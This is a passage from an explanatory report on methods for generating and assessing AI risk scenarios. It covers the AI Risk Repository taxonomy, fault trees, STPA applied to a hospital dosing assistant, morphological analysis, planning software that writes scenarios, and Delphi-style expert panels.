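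Removing names from the training data would have protected the patient but not the woman who moved, because the model had memorised nothing about her and the posts were public. For the clinic scenario, an analyst would need to estimate how often a model repeats its training data. For the stalker scenario, they would need to estimate how often such inferences are correct and how many people would act on them. The heading supplied only a type of harm, so the writer had to add the actor, the order of events, the safeguard and the victim.

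The causal classification can help with this work. It would class the clinic's leak as an unintended result of an AI system's action after release, and the stalking as a human's intentional act after release. Leaving aside "other", there are eight such combinations (2 × 2 × 2), so trying each one on each of the 24 subdomains gives a team 192 prompts. Some will produce nothing plausible, but a team that thinks of privacy only as accidental leaks would have to consider the stalker too.

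### What the counts measure

The percentages in the table measure how often each risk appears in published frameworks, so they are not a guide to which risks matter most. Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity, but they call for others to assess both. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has since collected ratings of the 24 subdomains from 272 experts.

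The number of frameworks that include a risk is an imperfect measure even of attention, because some frameworks repeat others. Weidinger and various colleagues published related taxonomies in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the repository counts all three, although its documentation describes some of their risks as near-identical. The three are among the 12 frameworks that include unequal performance across groups, but counting them as one would lower that risk's share of frameworks only from 16 to 14 per cent. Borrowing between different teams is harder to correct for. The repository excludes documents that merely cite other people's classifications, but it includes several literature reviews, which may well repeat risks from papers also in the collection.

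Some of the repetition arises because the repository includes frameworks built from incident data. Those added in December 2025 include the incident study by Li and colleagues and a taxonomy that the research organisation MITRE built from 135 chatbot incidents. If an analyst finds the same harm in an incident database and in the repository, both entries may be based on the same newspaper article.

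The number of entries also depends on how finely each author divides a subject. Multi-agent risks and lack of transparency each make up 3 per cent of all entries, although only five frameworks mention the former and 22 mention the latter. The choice of documents also affects the results. In the 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues found that authors attributed 51 per cent of risks to AI systems, and the current figure is 42 per cent. It seems likelier that the mix of documents changed than that AI systems now cause a smaller share of risks.

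### Overlapping headings

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap, but they file each coded risk under the single domain that fits best. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or misuse. The misinformation domain is meant for accidental falsehoods, so a reader who looks only there will miss most deliberate ones. An early draft gave autonomous weapons their own heading among system failures. The final version treats them mainly as misuse, although the team notes that they can also malfunction and cause harm their operators never intended.

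One person usually made these choices and discussed some cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues concede that having two people extract and code each risk would reduce errors, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. Their main defence is that they coded what each author wrote without guessing what the author meant.

Overlap causes the most trouble when an analyst adds up risks by subdomain. Some subdomains, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, are conditions that make harm more likely, while others, such as environmental harm, are outcomes. Suppose a developer racing its rivals skips a security review, an attacker exploits the resulting vulnerability, and thousands of medical records leak. This one scenario involves competitive dynamics, security vulnerabilities and compromise of privacy. An analyst who estimated the three subdomains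 separately and added the results would count the same leak three times.

### Gaps and inherited vocabulary

A literature review cannot find a harm that nobody has published. It also gives no sign that anything is missing, because the team measures the documents against a list of headings drawn from those same documents. The 2024 version had 23 subdomains, and the broadest framework covered 16 of them. Multi-agent risks were not among the 23, so leaving them out did not lower a framework's count. The average of eight out of 24 compares individual frameworks with all of them combined. Their coverage of the ways AI can actually cause harm is unknown and may be much lower. Earlier lists had missed, for example, the flood of synthetic submissions that Li and colleagues found in incident reports.

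Existing taxonomies also influence new ones. Six of the repository's seven domains are based on the six areas in Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy, which covered only language models. Slattery and colleagues widened the definitions to cover other systems, and they acknowledge that an existing framework imposes a particular "lens" on everything coded with it. They accepted this because adapting one produces a coherent classification faster than building one from scratch.

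Other projects have now adopted the repository's headings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses them to code real incidents, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project that mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of AI risks. With shared headings, researchers can check whether any law addresses a harm that keeps occurring. However, a harm without a heading may go uncounted in the literature, the incident data and the law at once.

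### Risk cards and causal claims

Other ways of using the literature keep more of the detail a scenario needs. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) proposes a standard record for each risk. Each card names and describes the risk, places it in existing taxonomies, and gives evidence or a realistic scenario of the harm. It also lists who may be harmed and how, the conditions required for the harm to occur, and examples of harmful outputs from existing models.

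The entry on conditions is especially useful because many outputs do no harm just by being read. In the stalking scenario, the output is the name of a neighbourhood, which is dangerous only because of who asked. A card for this risk would list the victims as people in hiding and the condition as a user who has the target's posts and can travel to her. It would still leave out the order of events and the point where the filter failed. Cards are also harder to fill in for future systems, since the examples should come from real exchanges where possible.

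An analyst can also extract causal claims, which state that one thing leads to another under certain conditions. The race that ended in leaked medical records is a chain of such claims, and each one appears in the repository's descriptions of its subdomains: competition leads companies to cut corners on safety, cutting corners leads to insecure systems, and insecure systems let attackers reach private data. The repository files these claims under separate headings, and joining them again gives the outline of a scenario. A paper by Chin, one of the frameworks added in December 2025, models pathways of this kind for six catastrophic risks, including attacks on computer systems and a gradual loss of control over AI.

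When a scenario combines claims from different papers, the links between them need checking, because the claims may hold under different conditions. A paper on competition may concern the largest AI companies, while a paper on data theft may have tested a small model that none of those companies would release. Long chains of claims can also sound more convincing than they should. If each of four links holds half the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds about 6 per cent of the time.

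### Harms that have not happened yet

The main advantage of the literature over incident data is that it can describe a harm before it occurs. Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy labels each risk as observed or anticipated. The version that Slattery and colleagues reproduce lists ten of each, with fraud among the anticipated risks. The taxonomy described criminals using a model to imitate a particular person and ask that person's contacts for money. Three years later, impersonation and identity theft were the most common specific harms in the incidents that Li and colleagues studied. A bank that wrote this scenario in 2022 would have had time to prepare, although fraud was not hard to foresee.

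Some anticipated harms have experimental support. Slattery and colleagues cite a test of driving models trained on either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. When the models shared a road, they blocked traffic in 77.5 per cent of the test scenarios, although all of them had been trained to clear a path. A city that plans to license two fleets of driverless taxis can use this result to build a scenario in which an ambulance arrives too late, even if no such incident has happened yet.

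Other entries are supported only by argument. Two of the 74 frameworks mention the possible mistreatment of AI systems, which would be a harm only if such systems can have experiences, and philosophers disagree about that. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that draw on its data to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. A scenario writer can also note whether each candidate scenario is based on a case, an experiment or an argument, so that the people choosing what to assess do not mistake a frequently repeated argument for a recorded harm.

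## Scenarios derived by breaking a system down step by step

Incident records and taxonomies list harms that other people have encountered or imagined, mostly in other systems. A team can also start from its own system. It draws a model of how the system works, then goes through the model in a fixed order and asks what could go wrong at each point.

For example, a hospital might use an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and suggests a dose of medicine. A pharmacist checks the suggestion and releases it, and a nurse gives the drug. Even in this small system, the established methods produce different scenarios because they have different starting points.

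### Back from a wrong dose, forward from a missing unit

A fault tree starts from the accident. The analyst writes "wrong dose given" at the top of a page and asks what would be enough to cause it. Leaving aside mistakes by the nurse, the assistant must suggest a wrong dose and the pharmacist must release it. The analyst then asks what would be enough to cause each of these events. The suggestion could be wrong because the patient's weight arrived without its unit, because the drug table is out of date, or because the model misread a correct record, and any one of these is enough. The pharmacist could miss the error because of a long queue or because the screen hides the patient's weight. Each combination of causes that is enough to produce the accident is a candidate scenario, so this tree contains six (3 × 2).

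The tree also shows how to combine probabilities. Suppose the assistant gets one dose in 100 wrong and the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in ten. If the two failures are independent, the chance that an order ends in a wrong dose is:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is one order in 1,000. But suppose a fifth of the assistant's errors come from a wrong weight in the patient's record. The pharmacist checks the dose against the same record, so it looks right, and all of these errors get through. The pharmacist still catches nine in ten of the others:

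(0.002 × 1) + (0.008 × 0.1) = 0.0028

The true figure is almost three times the first one. A more careful pharmacist could not bring it below 0.002, because even careful checking cannot detect a wrong weight that both checks rely on.

Shared causes of this kind have made professional estimates wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe an aircraft battery that its maker expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves should have cleared the smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves. In the hospital, the pharmacist's attention may depend on the assistant, since people tend to check less carefully after months of correct suggestions. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

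An event tree runs in the other direction, starting from a trigger such as a weight entered without its unit. The analyst asks whether the assistant would request the unit, whether the pharmacist would notice if it didn't, and whether the nurse would notice if the pharmacist didn't. Each answer opens a branch, and each complete path is a scenario.

The event tree also includes the branches where a safeguard works, so it can reveal harms that nobody was looking for. In one branch, the pharmacist notices the missing unit and sends the order back. The ward takes four hours to find a scale, and a child with a serious infection gets the right dose too late. A fault tree for "wrong dose given" would not contain this scenario, because the dose was right. However, the event tree covers only the triggers that somebody thought to start from.

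### One part at a time

An analyst can begin a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) without an accident or a trigger. The analyst lists every part of the system and asks how each could fail and what would follow. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applies FMEA to a text-to-image product, the list can consist of a component's functions or the steps in a process. The first few rows for the hospital might look like this.

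| Part | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Holds last year's weight | A child who has grown gets too little |
| Assistant | Applies the adult maximum to a child | Overdose |
| Pharmacist's screen | Cuts off the last digit | Pharmacist sees 5 mg and releases 50 mg |
| Nurse | Repeats a dose after a shift change | Double dose |

The method is tedious, but that is part of its value, because somebody has to consider every item on the list. Few people asked to imagine an AI accident would think of a badly designed screen, for example. FMEA's weakness is that it considers failures one at a time, so it can miss a harm that requires two small failures at once. It also doesn't cover accidents in which nothing fails.

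Accidents happen even when no part of a system fails. Suppose a hospital lets nurses record doses at the end of a shift. A nurse gives a child a painkiller at six in the evening and will record it at eight. At seven the assistant finds no recent dose in the record and suggests a full one. The pharmacist checks the dose against the child's weight, finds it correct and releases it, and a second nurse gives it. The child has now had two doses in an hour, although the assistant, the pharmacist and both nurses did what the hospital asked of them.

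In one of the real cases that Leveson and Thomas have collected, an anti-theft device brought car ferries in Washington state to a standstill even though it worked perfectly. A rental company had fitted its cars with the device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries moved the cars, and the disabled cars then blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived.

### Control and feedback

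STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is designed to find accidents of this kind as well as ordinary failures. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which someone or something gives instructions, gets feedback on the results, and adjusts. Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, which can be anything that matters to the people involved, and then names the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For the hospital, one loss is a patient's death or injury, and one hazard is that a patient has more of a drug in their body than the limit for their weight. The handbook suggests listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. An analyst who writes "the assistant miscalculates" has already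 settled on a cause and may not look for others, such as a nurse recording doses late.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. The pharmacist controls the patient's doses through the nurse, and gets back weights, test results and doses already given through the record. The team also notes on the diagram what each controller believes about the situation, which the handbook calls a process model. In the double-dose case, the pharmacist believed that the child had received nothing recently, because information to the contrary had not yet arrived.

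The third step is to identify how each instruction in the diagram could be unsafe. There are four ways, shown here for the pharmacist's decision to release a drug.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pharmacist holds back an antibiotic from a patient with sepsis |
| Wrongly given | The pharmacist releases a painkiller an hour after the last dose |
| Wrong time or order | The pharmacist releases a blood thinner before the clotting test is back |
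| Wrong duration | The pharmacist lets a morphine drip continue after the patient's breathing has slowed |

Every entry has to state its context. Releasing a painkiller is a routine part of a pharmacist's job, and it is dangerous here only because it happens "an hour after the last dose". The first row is easy to forget in a project about AI errors, but a pharmacist who distrusts the assistant and blocks its good suggestions can also kill a patient.

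In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe instruction could come about. The analyst looks for missing or false information, mistaken beliefs, bad rules and broken parts, and also for safe instructions that are not carried out properly. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold, which produces a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer's process model then wrongly shows that the craft has landed, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the lander crashes. The handbook describes the same sequence for the Mars Polar Lander, whose engines stopped 40 metres above the surface.

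This last step is the least mechanical of the four, so two analysts with the same table of unsafe instructions can end up with different scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI products: a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each product. Besides injury, the losses they listed included patients' privacy and comfort, a doctor's reputation and artists' creativity.

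Many of the unsafe actions they found happened long before anyone used the product. For example, the team preparing data for the sepsis warning could choose the wrong clinical variables, and the developers of an image generator could receive incomplete safety requirements. In one common loss scenario, the people who assembled a dataset had no line of communication with the people who later trained a model on it. The control diagram shows this gap as a missing arrow. A fault tree that starts from a failure at the bedside could in principle reach back this far, but only if its author thought of the possibility.

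Rismani and colleagues found that an AI system can change its place in the diagram without any change to its software. The sepsis warning was meant to support doctors' decisions, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on it, the warning in effect controls them. The same would happen with the dosing assistant if the hospital made pharmacists justify in writing every suggestion they rejected. Rismani and colleagues also found a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA seldom considers, in which an update, retraining or a new use changes what the system can do but the safeguards stay the same. For the hospital, a team could write a scenario in which an update lets the assistant suggest chemotherapy doses and the pharmacist on night duty has no training in chemotherapy.

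The study shows that the method can be applied to AI products, though doing so takes time. For the insulin system alone, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The study is weaker evidence that the method finds most of what could go wrong. One person carried out the analyses, though they were checked against the literature and by experts, and the team does not claim that its types of loss scenario are exhaustive. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier attempts to extend STPA to machine learning because it was unclear how effective and general those attempts were.

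Researchers also disagree about how closely an analyst should examine a model's inner workings. Qi and colleagues propose a version that describes a neural network's functions layer by layer, and demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake. Rismani and colleagues limited their analysis to the processes of developing and using a model, because the people they spoke to could see little of what the model had learned and could not control it. Only the second approach is practical for a hospital that buys its assistant from a supplier.

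### Combining the values of several factors

Morphological analysis needs no diagram of the system. The team picks a few factors, lists the possible values of each and examines every combination. For the hospital the factors might be these:

- **Source of the error:** a missing unit, an old drug table, another patient's record, a mistake by the model
- **Who checks:** a ward pharmacist, a pharmacist on call, a software alarm, nobody
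- **Place:** intensive care, a general ward, an outpatient clinic, the patient's home

Three factors with four values each give 4³, or 64, combinations. The team then looks for pairs of values that cannot occur together. If a ward pharmacist never checks doses for patients at home, excluding that pair removes four combinations, one for each source of error, and leaves 60.

Checking pairs of values instead of full combinations saves little work here, because three factors with four values each have 48 pairs and 64 combinations. The savings grow quickly as factors are added. Six such factors have 240 pairs and 4,096 combinations.

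The same efficiency magnifies mistakes. Some hospitals treat seriously ill patients at home, and a ward pharmacist may well check those doses. An analyst who had never heard of such a scheme would delete four possible scenarios at once, and nobody would look at them again.

The final choice among the remaining combinations can be harder to follow than the exclusions. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) gives a hypothetical example of an army deciding how many vehicles to buy. A related technique produced three factors (superior firepower, skill in negotiation, and logistics), each with three levels, which makes 27 combinations. The experts kept three of them as plausible futures. All three have the same level of logistics, so the set varies only two factors, and the paper does not explain why the experts rejected the other 24. If a real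 team recorded no reasons, its successors would have the same difficulty following its choice.

### From what an AI system can do to what could follow

A team building a morphological grid has to think of the factors itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) instead gives assessors a standard list of aspects of an AI system, so that they don't just return to the hazards everyone already talks about. The list includes the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do).

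Wisakanto and colleagues start from the premise that part-by-part analysis works poorly for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, find a failure rate for each and combine the rates mathematically. A neural network has no such parts. Developers also keep changing it, and it can fail in ways that no designer foresaw. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

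The assessor traces pathways forward from each aspect to possible harms to society, and backward from harms to the aspects that could produce them. In the hospital example, the assessor would start from the assistant's knowledge of pharmacology and its ability to write to the patient's record. Tracing forward from the ability to write to the record, the assessor might find that the assistant could copy a mistaken weight into it, which the radiology and anaesthesia departments would later rely on. Tracing backward from a poisoning, the assessor might reach a member of staff who asks the assistant which overdose would look natural. None of the earlier diagrams of the hospital would have suggested that scenario, because they all assumed that people use the assistant to treat patients.

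Assessors then place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which can each span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the suggested formula for likelihood has three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

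The main objection also comes from Murray and colleagues, who call the result systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Combining ten capabilities, ten fields of knowledge and ten affordances, for example, would give 1,000 starting points before anyone had traced a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors sample the possible hazards rather than list them all, which makes the work manageable but limits the assessment to what they sample. Murray and colleagues have a milder form of the same problem, because they model only a small selection of the 560 cells in their own cyberattack grid, which combines attackers, targets and types of attack.

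### Software that writes the chains of events

A grid shows which conditions go together but not the order of events that leads to them. Somebody still has to write those events for a combination such as "missing unit, pharmacist on call, general ward". Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, does this automatically with planning software. Such software normally searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, but Polyscene has no goal and searches for every ending that a limited number of events can reach.

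An analyst first writes down the events that can happen, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The analyst also states what every actor wants, which outcomes matter to the organisation, and which facts distinguish one ending from another. A script then fills in the starting situation from public data. The software examines the possible chains of events up to a maximum number of events, called the budget, and discards those that break a rule. In the study of wars, for instance, one country can attack another only after a threat, sanction or similar pressure between them. The software then returns one story for each distinct ending.

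The war study produced the set of eight narratives that starts from 1 January 2021. It covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and used 65 kinds of event from an existing classification of international news. Limited to five events, the program took about eight seconds on a laptop. Across the eight narratives, five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war.

Three of those five pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two, Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States, had not. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace went to war. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance (10 in 455) of including all three that fought.

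Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The news data already showed seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile in the last week of 2020, including all three that went to war. The program improved on the news data by dropping two pairs that stayed at peace (China–United States and Russia–Israel) and by supplying the stories.

The narratives' endings were more accurate than the events leading up to them. In the narrative that leads to Russia's attack, Ukraine appeals for support to Iran, which the data listed as hostile to Ukraine and which later supplied Russia with drones. The set also missed most of the overlap between the wars. In one narrative Iran fights both Israel and the United States, but in none does either conflict coincide with the war in Ukraine, as both did. Five events are too few to include that overlap. Raising the budget from four to five, six and seven increased the number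 of narratives from five to eight, nine and eleven, and the largest set did include simultaneous wars in Ukraine and between Iran and the United States.

A second study looked at manufacturers and a refiner whose supplies come by sea, through the Panama or Suez canals, the Strait of Hormuz or Baltimore's port. It covered five events, with three possible outcomes for each route.

| Route | What happened by January 2026 | What the set contained |
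|---|---|---|
| Suez | A grounded ship blocked the canal in March 2021 | The blockage |
| Suez | Ships avoided the Red Sea from December 2023, after attacks | The detour, but caused by a blockage |
| Suez | Tesla, Volvo and others halted European plants in January 2024 | No stopped factory |
| Panama | Drought cut traffic, and Maersk moved some cargo by rail | A detour by sea, caused by a blockage |
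| Baltimore | A ship brought down a bridge and closed the port in March 2024 | A closed port and diverted ships |
| Hormuz | None of the three outcomes | Three outcomes that did not occur |

The two misses have different causes. In the Suez model, a factory could stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock, which is too long a chain for the five-event limit. Even allowing seven events added no new outcome. The Panama model had no railway, so it could not have produced Maersk's solution however many events were allowed.

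Anyone who writes a model in 2026 and starts it in 2021 knows what happened in between, so Abdelwahed and colleagues took some precautions against hindsight. They set the thresholds for hostile relations using data from 2020, took the kinds of shipping event from sources from before 2021, and call the comparison a "retrospective interpretation" rather than a test. They also disclose that they used the 2021 Suez blockage to set the threshold for a closed route, and they exclude that blockage from their count of successes.

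Hindsight can influence the choice of what to study, before any threshold is set. The clearest sign is the inclusion of Baltimore. An analyst listing four vulnerable shipping routes in January 2021 would naturally have named Suez, Panama and Hormuz, but would have been unlikely to add Baltimore, which became known as vulnerable only when the bridge fell. The six countries also include every party to three later wars. The definition of war changed too. The model requires at least 280 uses of force by each side in a week of news reports, while the later comparison counts a two-day exchange of strikes as a war.

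A model written after the events probably reflects hindsight, because the people writing it already know which rules turned out to matter. They could reduce the problem by running the finished model on randomly chosen countries and dates. A cleaner test would be to publish a set of scenarios that starts from today, with the rules and scoring fixed in advance, and later compare it with what happened.

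### How finely to divide a scenario

A scenario's length depends partly on how its author counts events. In the Suez model, the factory never stopped, but a stoppage would have fitted within the limit on events if the model had treated "the stock runs out" as one event. Every method in which events follow one another requires a similar decision about how much to count as one step.

Murray and colleagues set out the considerations in most detail. They build scenarios to estimate them, starting from the harmful event and working back through the steps it requires, much as in a fault tree. Smaller steps are easier to estimate. An expert asked for the chance that a hospital gives a wrong dose has to weigh the software, the staff and the patients together. The chance that a pharmacist overlooks a tenfold error is a narrower question that an experiment could answer. Small steps also show where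 a safeguard would help most, and analysts can match them to a particular test of the model's abilities.

A little evidence suggests that experts can judge steps of this size. Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one reviewer in one field.

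When dividing a step into smaller ones, an analyst can leave out some of the ways it fails. Suppose a hospital tests its pharmacists by planting 100 wrong doses, and they miss ten. The analyst lists three ways to miss one: the pharmacist never opens the record (four cases), opens it but ignores the weight (three), or makes an error in checking the sum (one). These account for eight cases. In the other two, a colleague had approved a batch of orders on the pharmacist's behalf, which the analyst had not listed. The overall count of ten includes those two cases even if nobody thinks of their cause, but the more detailed model omits them and makes the hospital look safer than it is.

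Splitting a scenario into detailed steps can also produce one that nobody believes in. One expert may estimate the chance of a missed error while picturing a tired pharmacist at night, and another may estimate the chance of serious injury while picturing a day ward with a doctor close by. The product of their estimates then describes a situation that neither expert had in mind. Experts who estimate the outcome as a whole are answering the same question, even if they imagine different routes to it. More steps also mean more questions for the experts, and these can soon become too many to be practical.

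Murray and colleagues therefore divide a step only until an expert can estimate it and it shows each way AI could make a difference. They leave out steps that the scenario doesn't need and steps that would count the same failure twice. They also avoid steps whose result could lead the scenario down a different path. That keeps the calculation simple, but alternative paths then need separate scenarios and will be missed if nobody writes them.

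Their most useful rule is that dividing a step usually adds more error than it removes if records show how often the step fails but not why. The hospital with the planted doses should therefore keep its figure of ten in 100 for the estimate, though it can still list the individual causes when it decides what to repair.

### What the model of the system leaves out

All of these methods can find only scenarios that the analyst's model of the system can express. Polyscene could not generate a scenario in which cargo moved by rail because its model had no railway. A morphological grid that lists four sources of error cannot produce a fifth, and a fault tree for "wrong dose given" does not cover a correct dose given late. Following the procedure more carefully does not reveal scenarios that the model leaves out.

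STPA covers more than most methods because its diagrams include people, rules and organisations. But Leveson and Thomas point out that a control structure usually doesn't show purely physical relationships, such as which components are close together or how a fire would spread. In the hospital pharmacy, two drugs in nearly identical vials may stand side by side on a shelf. The assistant suggests the right dose, the pharmacist releases it, and the nurse picks up the wrong vial. An analyst could easily add the shelf to the model, but would first have to know about it, and the technician who fills it is the person most likely to know.

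## Scenarios drawn from expert workshops and Delphi panels

The technician who stocks the pharmacy shelf could warn an analyst that two vials look alike, but probably won't unless asked. If the analysis needs more candidate scenarios, the analyst can ask "What could go wrong on this ward?", and if it needs a frequency estimate for an existing scenario, "How often would a nurse pick up the wrong vial?"

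Organisers use expert panels both to generate scenarios and to rate them, sometimes under the same name, so the two uses are easy to confuse. A large, well-run panel that rates a list of risks may still add no scenarios, because the organisers wrote the list beforehand. The two uses also call for different treatment of disagreement, since an estimate far from all the others is often a mistake, while a scenario that only one person wrote down may be a valid one that the others overlooked.

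### Asking what could happen

The Delphi method traditionally opens with a question that experts answer in their own words. The organisers write to each expert separately, merge the replies into one list and send it back for additions. The experts give ratings only in later rounds. The wording of the opening question considerably affects the replies. Experts asked to name "the risks of the dosing assistant" tend to reply with headings such as "errors" or "bias". Asking them to describe how a patient comes to harm although the assistant suggested the right dose requires them to supply a sequence of events, and it rules out the failure that comes to mind first, a wrong dose.

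A scenario can get lost when the organisers merge the replies. If the technician writes about the look-alike vials and an organiser files this under "human error", the panel will rate human error, and nobody will think of moving the vials. Organisers can guard against this by merging only replies that describe the same events and keeping the original wording next to each entry.

The nominal group technique fits the same work into one meeting. The chair reads out a question, and everyone writes down ideas in silence for perhaps ten minutes. The technique is called "nominal" because during this stage the participants are a group in name only. The chair then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time and writing it on a board without discussion, until nobody has any left. The group then clarifies each idea, and the members rank the ideas privately.

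The silent period keeps the first speaker from steering the group. If the hospital's head of IT opens an ordinary discussion with a story about a software error, the next few contributions will probably be about software too, and the technician may not mention a shelf because it seems off topic. Going round the table also helps, because the technician's first idea goes on the board before the head of IT's second. The private ranking at the end screens the ideas, so a team that only wants candidate scenarios can skip it.

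Both methods produce short items, such as "wrong vial", that nobody can assess until a trigger, a failed safeguard and a harm are added. A scenario workshop gives participants time to work these out.

### A workshop on the future of advanced AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a set of scenarios called *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG staff did most of the work, and outside experts commented in structured feedback sessions.

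The staff began with 25 parameters, which were open questions whose answers could change major policy decisions. They cut these to nine by dropping parameters they saw mainly as causes or consequences of the others. For example, they dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The remaining nine included whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models. Each parameter could be true or false, which gives 512 (2⁹) combinations.

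The staff then ruled out pairs and triplets of values, as in the morphological analysis of the hospital. For instance, they excluded an AI race in which the American and Chinese governments each launch a project of more than $10 billion before AI has automated AI research. They reasoned that AI was unlikely to become a high enough national security priority until then. This exclusion removed 128 combinations at once, though the excluded case looks possible.

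They also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG explains that misuse matters more to policymakers, and does not call such futures unlikely. But a reader who took the scenarios as a survey of plausible futures would conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

Another exclusion seems to have removed more than the staff intended. One parameter, "clear front-runner", is true if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another, "narrow US lead over China", is true if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The staff ruled out futures in which both are true and there is no international agreement. The two parameters contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese front-runner satisfies both, because an American developer that is behind is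 also less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule excludes every future in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead and there is no international agreement. The explanation of the rule wrongly describes the second parameter as an American lead of at least a year, so the staff probably excluded these futures by accident.

Together, the four exclusions that CFG explains would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The staff then sorted the remaining combinations into roughly ten groups by discussing which states of the world the set must include. This step reduced the number by a far larger factor than the formal rules did, and it is the hardest for an outsider to check.

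The staff knew that people differ about what is plausible, and they relied on the outside experts to challenge scenarios or name missing ones. This safeguard is sensible, but the experts mostly worked from drafts, and it is probably easier to correct a finished scenario than to notice that another is missing. Outside experts would check coverage better if they wrote their own scenarios before seeing any drafts.

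### Asking for numbers

Once a scenario is written, experts can estimate how likely or how damaging it is. In a Delphi panel that does this, the experts give reasons for their estimates, and the organisers share those reasons anonymously, with a summary of the estimates, before anyone revises. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's estimate from counting for more than a junior analyst's. Reading each other's reasons also lets experts who misread a definition correct themselves.

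The IDEA protocol changes the Delphi method by letting the experts talk to one another. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI describe how they use it. In the "investigate" step, each expert receives the whole risk model with background material, privately estimates every value and writes down the reasoning. In the "discuss" step, the organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of where they differ most. In the "estimate" step, each expert answers again in private, without having to agree or change anything. The organisers then aggregate the second estimates and show the experts the result.

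For each estimate, experts state the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies within their range. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence by making experts imagine how the number could be very low or very high before they give a best guess. An expert who starts with a best guess of 10 per cent may simply add and subtract a little to get a range.

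Suppose a pharmacist estimates how often colleagues miss a tenfold overdose and answers 4 per cent, 25 per cent, 10 per cent and "80 per cent sure". Another pharmacist may give a similar range but feel only 60 per cent sure of it, so the two ranges don't mean the same thing. A common remedy is to stretch each range to one level of confidence, such as 90 per cent, by multiplying its distance from the best guess:

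lowest: 10 − (10 − 4) × 90/80 = 3.25 per cent

highest: 10 + (25 − 10) × 90/80 ≈ 26.9 per cent

The second pharmacist's range would grow by half. None of this produces a new scenario. If the real problem is that the pharmacist never sees certain orders, an expert can say so in the written reasons, but the form has no box for it.

### What 272 experts rated

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts only to assess a ready-made list of risks, the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming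 business as usual and once assuming that organisations and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

On average, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With the measures in place, no risk fell below 5 per cent, and five stayed above 10 per cent: the three shown in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

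| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

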